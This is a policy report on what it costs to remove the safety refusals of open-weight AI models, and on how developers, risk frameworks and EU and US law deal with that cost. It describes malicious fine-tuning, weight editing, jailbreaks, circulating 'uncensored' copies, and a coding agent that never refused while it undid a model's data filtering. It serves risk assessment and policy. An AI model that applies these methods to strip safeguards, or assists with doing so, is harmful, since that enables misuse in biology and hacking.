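Some of this evidence suggests that removal cost is a negligible obstacle to serious misuse. Novices fail in the laboratory even with models that have no filters, K3 attacked a network although nobody had removed its refusals, and criminals mostly get into companies by simpler means. Someone who accepts this evidence could reasonably argue that developers should work on other things, such as screening the companies that sell DNA or fixing software faster.

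That view compares only prices, but what matters is how much the removal helps the attacker. In the invented project, suppose a better model could coach a novice through the practical work and raise the chance of success at that stage from 5% to 25%. The whole project would become five times as likely to succeed. If the model refuses and nobody can remove the refusal, the project's chance stays at 0.3%. If the attacker can remove it for $10, that $10 buys the fivefold increase. The removal is still a tiny part of the budget, but it is now the cheapest way past the hardest stage.

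Cheap removal therefore matters more with each new model that is more capable at the scarce stage. Older models become more dangerous only if people build better tools around them.

Righetti, Lukosiute and Black argue in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that AI is also lowering the cost of removing safeguards. Lukosiute had worked as an AI engineer but had no background in biology. She used a coding agent, which did most of the work and never refused, to partly undo the data filtering in an open-weight model of genetic sequences. This took one weekend and about $760 in computing and agent fees.

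The result is less dramatic than it sounds because she had relevant engineering experience and could use other people's published code. The altered model's improvement on sequences it had not trained on was also not statistically significant. Righetti and colleagues say that other public models already do better, so the experiment added little risk. Still, it weakens the argument that a lack of skill will keep most people from undoing data filtering, at least where the missing data is public.

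They accept that computing and coding may not be what limits serious misuse. They estimate that training AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, cost about $1 million in 2021 and could cost as little as $50,000 now, while the scientific data behind it cost about $12 billion to gather. If harmful abilities in biology depend on such data, making safeguards cheaper to remove changes little as long as the data stays out of reach. They therefore recommend restricting access to the most dangerous new datasets and checking orders for synthetic DNA, since an attacker needs physical materials.

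Those physical checks could become less effective too. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, automated DNA synthesis and laboratory robots run by AI agents may turn some physical barriers into informational ones, which models are better at overcoming. The robot in *ABC-Bench* is an early and very limited example. If this trend continues, a novice could complete the practical stage by giving instructions to a machine, and a model's refusal might become one of the few obstacles left.

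Trials can show when this has happened, but they are slow. The trial by Hong and colleagues cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and companies released four new leading models while the participants were working. The METR post proposes running such trials about twice a year and tightening a closed model's safeguards if the results are bad. It says this plan does not work for irreversible releases, which include every open-weight model.

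## Using cost estimates in release decisions and in law

An estimate of what it costs to remove a model's safeguards helps a developer decide whether to publish the weights only if some plausible value would change the decision. For refusal training, every plausible value is low, so the decision depends mostly on what the model can do without refusals.

### A worked release decision

Suppose a company plans to publish a mixture-of-experts language model with 400 billion parameters, of which it uses about 25 billion for each token. At four bits per parameter, the weights take up 200 gigabytes, so someone who wanted to alter the model would probably rent a machine with eight H100s, for about $31 an hour at the median price. The table shows low and high values for each term in the cost formula. The hours of labour and the checking costs are guesses, and the other values come from the earlier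 measurements.

| Term | Low | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | $31 | $873 | One hour on the machine; or 92 GPU-hours of training, plus trial runs |
| Data | $0 | $180 | Published examples; or what Zhan and colleagues estimated for preparing theirs |
| Labour at $30 an hour | $60 | $1,200 | Two hours with an automated tool; or 40 hours of writing and fixing code |
| Checking | $10 | $100 | Test requests and reading the answers |
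| Chance of success | 80% | 50% | The share of ready-made models that worked in Hurtado's test; or a pessimistic guess |
| **Expected cost** | **$126** | **$4,706** | |

The high estimate is 37 times the low one, but the company has little reason to narrow the range. A criminal group can afford either sum, and once one person has paid to remove the safeguards, others can download the result as an add-on of about 2 gigabytes. The company should assume that people will use the model without its refusals, and spend its testing budget on finding out what they would gain from it.

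That depends on the misuse. The table compares an attack on a company's network with the release of a pathogen.

| | Breaking into a network | Releasing a pathogen |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest alternative | An altered copy of an open model that hacks equally well, free to download | The same, if an equally able open model exists; otherwise a jailbroken closed model, at over $14,200 |
| Binding obstacle | The model's ability, and checking its work | Laboratory skill, materials and equipment |
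| Result that would change the decision | The altered model completes attacks that altered versions of existing open models cannot | The altered model makes people much more successful at laboratory work than existing open models do |

Altered copies are easy to find. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reports that Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit, counted more than 29,000 listings on Hugging Face in autumn 2026 that advertised models as uncensored or without safeguards. If one of them hacks as well as the new model, even a safeguard that costs $50,000 to remove adds nothing to a hacker's costs. In that case, the company could publish the new model with ordinary refusals. It should reconsider if, for example, the new model with its safeguards removed took over the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network in six attempts out of ten, and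 Kimi K3 did so in only one.

In biology, a stronger safeguard might raise an attacker's costs. Suppose the new model gives better help than any other open model, and the company can raise the cost of restoring that help to $50,000 by filtering the training data. An attacker who would have paid at most $4,700 would then have to pay at least $14,200 for a jailbreak, so the filter adds at least $9,500 to the cost. That might stop a graduate student, though not a government. If a laboratory trial showed that the altered model raised novices' success rate from 5% to 25%, the company should not publish the new model with refusals as its only protection.

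The cost of removing a dangerous model's safeguards would by itself justify publishing the model only if no equally good alternative existed and even the richest likely attacker could not afford to remove them. No published test has shown a safeguard that expensive to remove.

### What developers test and publish

Few developers publish the evidence needed to make such a decision. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports for ten widely downloaded families of language models released in 2025, each from a different organisation. Six of the reports mentioned choosing or filtering training data for safety. Only OpenAI reported testing its model, gpt-oss, with malicious fine-tuning before release, and Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model with published tests of this kind. None of the ten reports mentioned tamper-resistant training, staged release, or methods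 for tracing altered copies.

They also checked six image and video generators, chosen because earlier research had linked them to deepfakes. Two of the reports had a few sentences on safe training data, and the others had nothing on any of these subjects.

The survey stops in October 2025, and developers may have used techniques they didn't report. Z.AI's staged release of GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's comparison of two versions of Kimi K3.1 Pro both came later, but neither company appears to have published test results for a maliciously fine-tuned version of its model.

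Testing costs too little to explain the gap. Casper and colleagues note that an attack of several thousand steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. For the invented 400-billion-parameter model, 40 attempts at the highest training estimate would cost about $14,000, a small fraction of the cost of building it. Casper and colleagues suggest that companies have weak incentives to work on durable safeguards. Researchers also lack a standard procedure, and some measure attacks in tokens while others use steps, computing or effort.

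Outsiders could run some of these tests once the weights are public, but Casper and colleagues report that some major open-weight developers don't consistently promise legal protection to people who test safeguards in good faith. A few create legal or technical obstacles to this testing, which are more likely to deter a university researcher than a criminal.

### What the 2026 risk framework asks for

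In their November 2026 framework, Tse and colleagues recommend several kinds of test:

- Before training, estimate the "safety gap", the difference in dangerous abilities between the model with its safeguards and the same model without them. They cite evidence that this gap grows with model size.
- Before release, attack the model by fine-tuning it, editing its weights and manipulating it as it runs, to see how dangerous it can become.
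- Give auditors full access to the weights and to the model's internal activity.
- Test the safeguards against a wide range of changes, including compression, merging with other models, and deleting parts of the network.
- Compare the model with existing tools and closed models, to find out how much risk the release adds.
- Repeat the affected tests after any important change to the training data, the model's design, its tools or the way the company releases it.

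They describe four types of attacker. The last column below adds rough costs from the earlier estimates, which the framework does not give.

| Attacker | What they can do | Cost of a useful altered model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | Run existing software, published jailbreaks and altered copies | Almost nothing |
| Skilled developers | Alter a model on one machine with public tools | Tens of dollars in computing, up to about 120 billion parameters |
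| Professional teams | Fine-tune whole models and build agents around them | Up to about $6,000 in computing for the largest |
| Well-resourced actors | Match a developer's expertise, private data and computing | Millions of dollars, to add new skills as well |

Publishing a model's weights gives all four groups access at once, whereas a company with a closed model can screen customers and watch how they use it. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to treat an open model as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one. They don't set a number for that level, but ask developers to weigh the model's abilities, the likely attackers, the setting in which people will use the model, and society's capacity to absorb the harm.

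The framework is voluntary and leaves a lot to judgement. Two companies could test the same model, reach opposite conclusions and both claim to have followed the framework. It doesn't specify an attack budget, so a developer could run a short, weak attack and report that the safeguards held. Z.AI, which co-wrote the framework, publishes open-weight models and would have to meet any stricter standard.

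The recommended amount of testing depends on how the model compares with the best closed models. A model that surpasses them needs the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit, while one well below them needs only light checks. Light checks could be too lenient, because an open model that trails the closed ones by some months may still be the best model anyone can run without refusals, in which case it would add a good deal to what an attacker can do. The comparison with existing tools might catch this if developers include altered open models in it.

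Tse and colleagues acknowledge another weakness in comparing each release only with what is already available. Each model may add a small, acceptable risk while the total keeps rising. In the worked case, the company could justify its release by pointing to an existing open model, and the next company could then point to the new one. Tse and colleagues suggest that developers regularly review whether the accumulated risk should change the threshold for release.

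### Computing thresholds in law

Some laws use the amount of computing that went into a model as a rough sign of how dangerous it might be. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Providers must evaluate these models, run adversarial tests, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Tse and colleagues note that these duties also apply to models under open licences. California's 2025 law on frontier models sets a higher threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

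Removing a model's refusals takes far less computation than these thresholds. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so a removal that used a million tokens on the invented model would take at most 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations, about one four-millionth of the European threshold.

According to Tse and colleagues, EU rules also make anyone who significantly changes the generality, capabilities or systemic risk of someone else's model a model provider, with a provider's duties. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines give an indicative threshold for such a change, which is using more than one third of the computing that trained the original model.

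For gpt-oss-120b, the threshold of one third of the original training compute is 700,000 GPU-hours, or $1.4 million at $2.00 an hour. Burzyński and colleagues spent $4 on the training that removed its refusals, which at that price is about two GPU-hours, or 1/350,000 of the threshold. The attack on filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* used much more text but still fell short of the threshold by a factor of about 600. Of the attackers described so far, only one like OpenAI's imagined opponent, with a budget in the millions, could exceed it.

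The threshold probably makes sense for its main purpose of sparing the many businesses that adapt models for ordinary work from a provider's duties. It is a poor measure of lost safeguards, because the amount of computing used in a modification is a weak guide to how much the risk changes. Since the one-third figure is only indicative, a regulator could argue that removing refusals significantly alters the systemic risk regardless of the computing used. Enforcing a provider's duties against an anonymous uploader would be difficult.

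Developers of the original model still have duties before release. According to *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), the EU's voluntary code of practice encourages open-weight developers to concentrate on safeguards before release, good documentation and warnings to later users, because monitoring a model after release is hard. Lawmakers could tie those duties to the removal cost, for instance by requiring developers to test the model without its safeguards if removing them costs less than a set amount. But the worked case suggests that almost every open model would fall below any sensible threshold, so a simpler rule would require the test for every open model above a certain level of ability.

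### Federal and state rules in the United States

American federal policy on powerful models is still mostly voluntary. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on testing models' hacking abilities. *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (Hendrix, 2026) includes a transcript in which the committee's chair says the order creates a classified benchmarking process and a voluntary framework for early government access. The benchmark is used to determine which models count as "covered frontier models", so the order relies on measured ability instead of computing power. For an open-weight model, that measurement would need to include a version without refusals. Hadley objects that nobody plans to measure systematically how models respond to people who ask for help with terrorism.

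In April 2026, members of the House Homeland Security Committee tried altered AI models at a closed briefing, according to Mediafax's *Inteligența artificială poate fi manipulată pentru a planifica atacuri teroriste*, which relays a report by Politico. The committee's chairman, Andrew Garbarino, said he asked one how someone might kidnap a member of Congress and got an answer in under three seconds.

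No bill aimed specifically at altered models seems to have followed. The main proposals cover developers:

- Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a July bill in the House that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies.
- Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, as reported by Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. It would also override state AI laws.
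- In October, a House Democrat published a draft to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, and the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee proposed a framework for catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

For open-weight models, the effect of a legal power depends mostly on when the government uses it. A shutdown order could stop a company's own service but not the copies that people have already downloaded. A power to block a model could work if the government used it before release, but using it well would require tests of the model with its safeguards removed. A duty of care, or rules that make it easier to sue developers, might push them to run those tests themselves, depending on whether courts hold them responsible for changes that other people make. Tse and colleagues consider that question unsettled.

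States have been moving faster than Congress. Mediafax reports that several have begun adopting their own rules, such as California's law. If the Senate draft passed, it could remove those rules and leave the federal test as the main one.

Lawmakers may focus on closed models first. Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings* reports that the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, got potentially harmful information about planning attacks from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok within 12 hours. Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested the tests, plans hearings in the new Congress. OpenAI replied that the testers had used an older version of ChatGPT.

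Hadley proposes requiring developers to test, before they publish a model, how well it resists having its refusals removed. He also wants legal duties to extend to companies that host models for others. Duties on hosts would probably matter most for models too large for people to run themselves.

### Arguments over open weights

The debate intensified in July 2026, when Kimi K3 came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that the Trump administration had weighed action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories accused of copying American ones through distillation (training one model on another's outputs). On 24 July, technology companies published a joint letter opposing restrictions, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026). PPC Land's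 *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter* counted 77 signatories around the time of publication, and Microsoft later reported more than 270. The signatories include Nvidia, Meta, Google, OpenAI and Hugging Face.

The signatories accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", but they oppose prohibition, arguing that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' to find and fix weaknesses. They add that closed models can also fail or be compromised by intruders, and that a few closed providers would be single points of failure. They ask for more computing power for researchers and startups, and for protections tied to demonstrated harms.

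Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on 27 July in a post published by Anthropic. He says the company has never advocated a ban and describes open models without dangerous capabilities as a public good. He argues that stopping American businesses from using Chinese open models would do nothing about misuse, because criminals are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He would rather restrict chip sales to China, act against large-scale distillation, and require safety testing for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

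He disagrees with the signatories about who gains from wide access. In biology, he fears that a capable model could help someone quickly weaponise a virus with widely available materials, while a defence would take years to produce. The novice trial gives some reason to doubt that models could provide this help, at least for mid-2025 models. The signatories have a better case in hacking, because a defender can use the same model to find and fix a flaw, though many organisations are slow to install fixes.

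Both sides have money at stake. Many signatories sell chips, hosting or products built on open models, and Anthropic sells access to closed ones. Amodei writes that protecting American AI companies from competition has never been his goal. The two sides nearly agree about removal, since neither relies on refusals to keep a published model safe. They disagree about what to do as a result. Testing altered models against the best available alternatives might settle that disagreement, but more accurate estimates of removal costs would not.

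Other researchers favour graded release. Özcan and colleagues, at the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, think developers should open a model only when there is credible evidence that they can manage its risks. They point out that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. They argue that licences don't solve this, since people have reportedly used Meta's models for Chinese military purposes even though the licence forbade it.

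Casper and colleagues describe technical options between closed and open release. In one, the developer keeps part of the model on its own servers, so users can't run it alone. An attacker would have to rebuild the missing part, and nobody knows well how the cost depends on the size of the model or the share the developer keeps. Another uses encryption that lets people run a model without reading its weights, but current methods handle only tens of millions of parameters, about one ten-thousandth the size of the invented model. Tse and colleagues, and Amodei, mention newer work on training a model in separable modules, so that a developer could withhold a dangerous skill and publish the rest. Researchers have so far shown this only at small scale.

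Most graded release schemes still end with public weights, and removing the safeguards then costs as much as if the developer had published the weights on the first day. The delay gives vetted testers time to find dangerous abilities and defenders time to fix software. This time is most valuable when the model is more capable than every other open model, and it ends early if a competitor publishes an equally capable model first.
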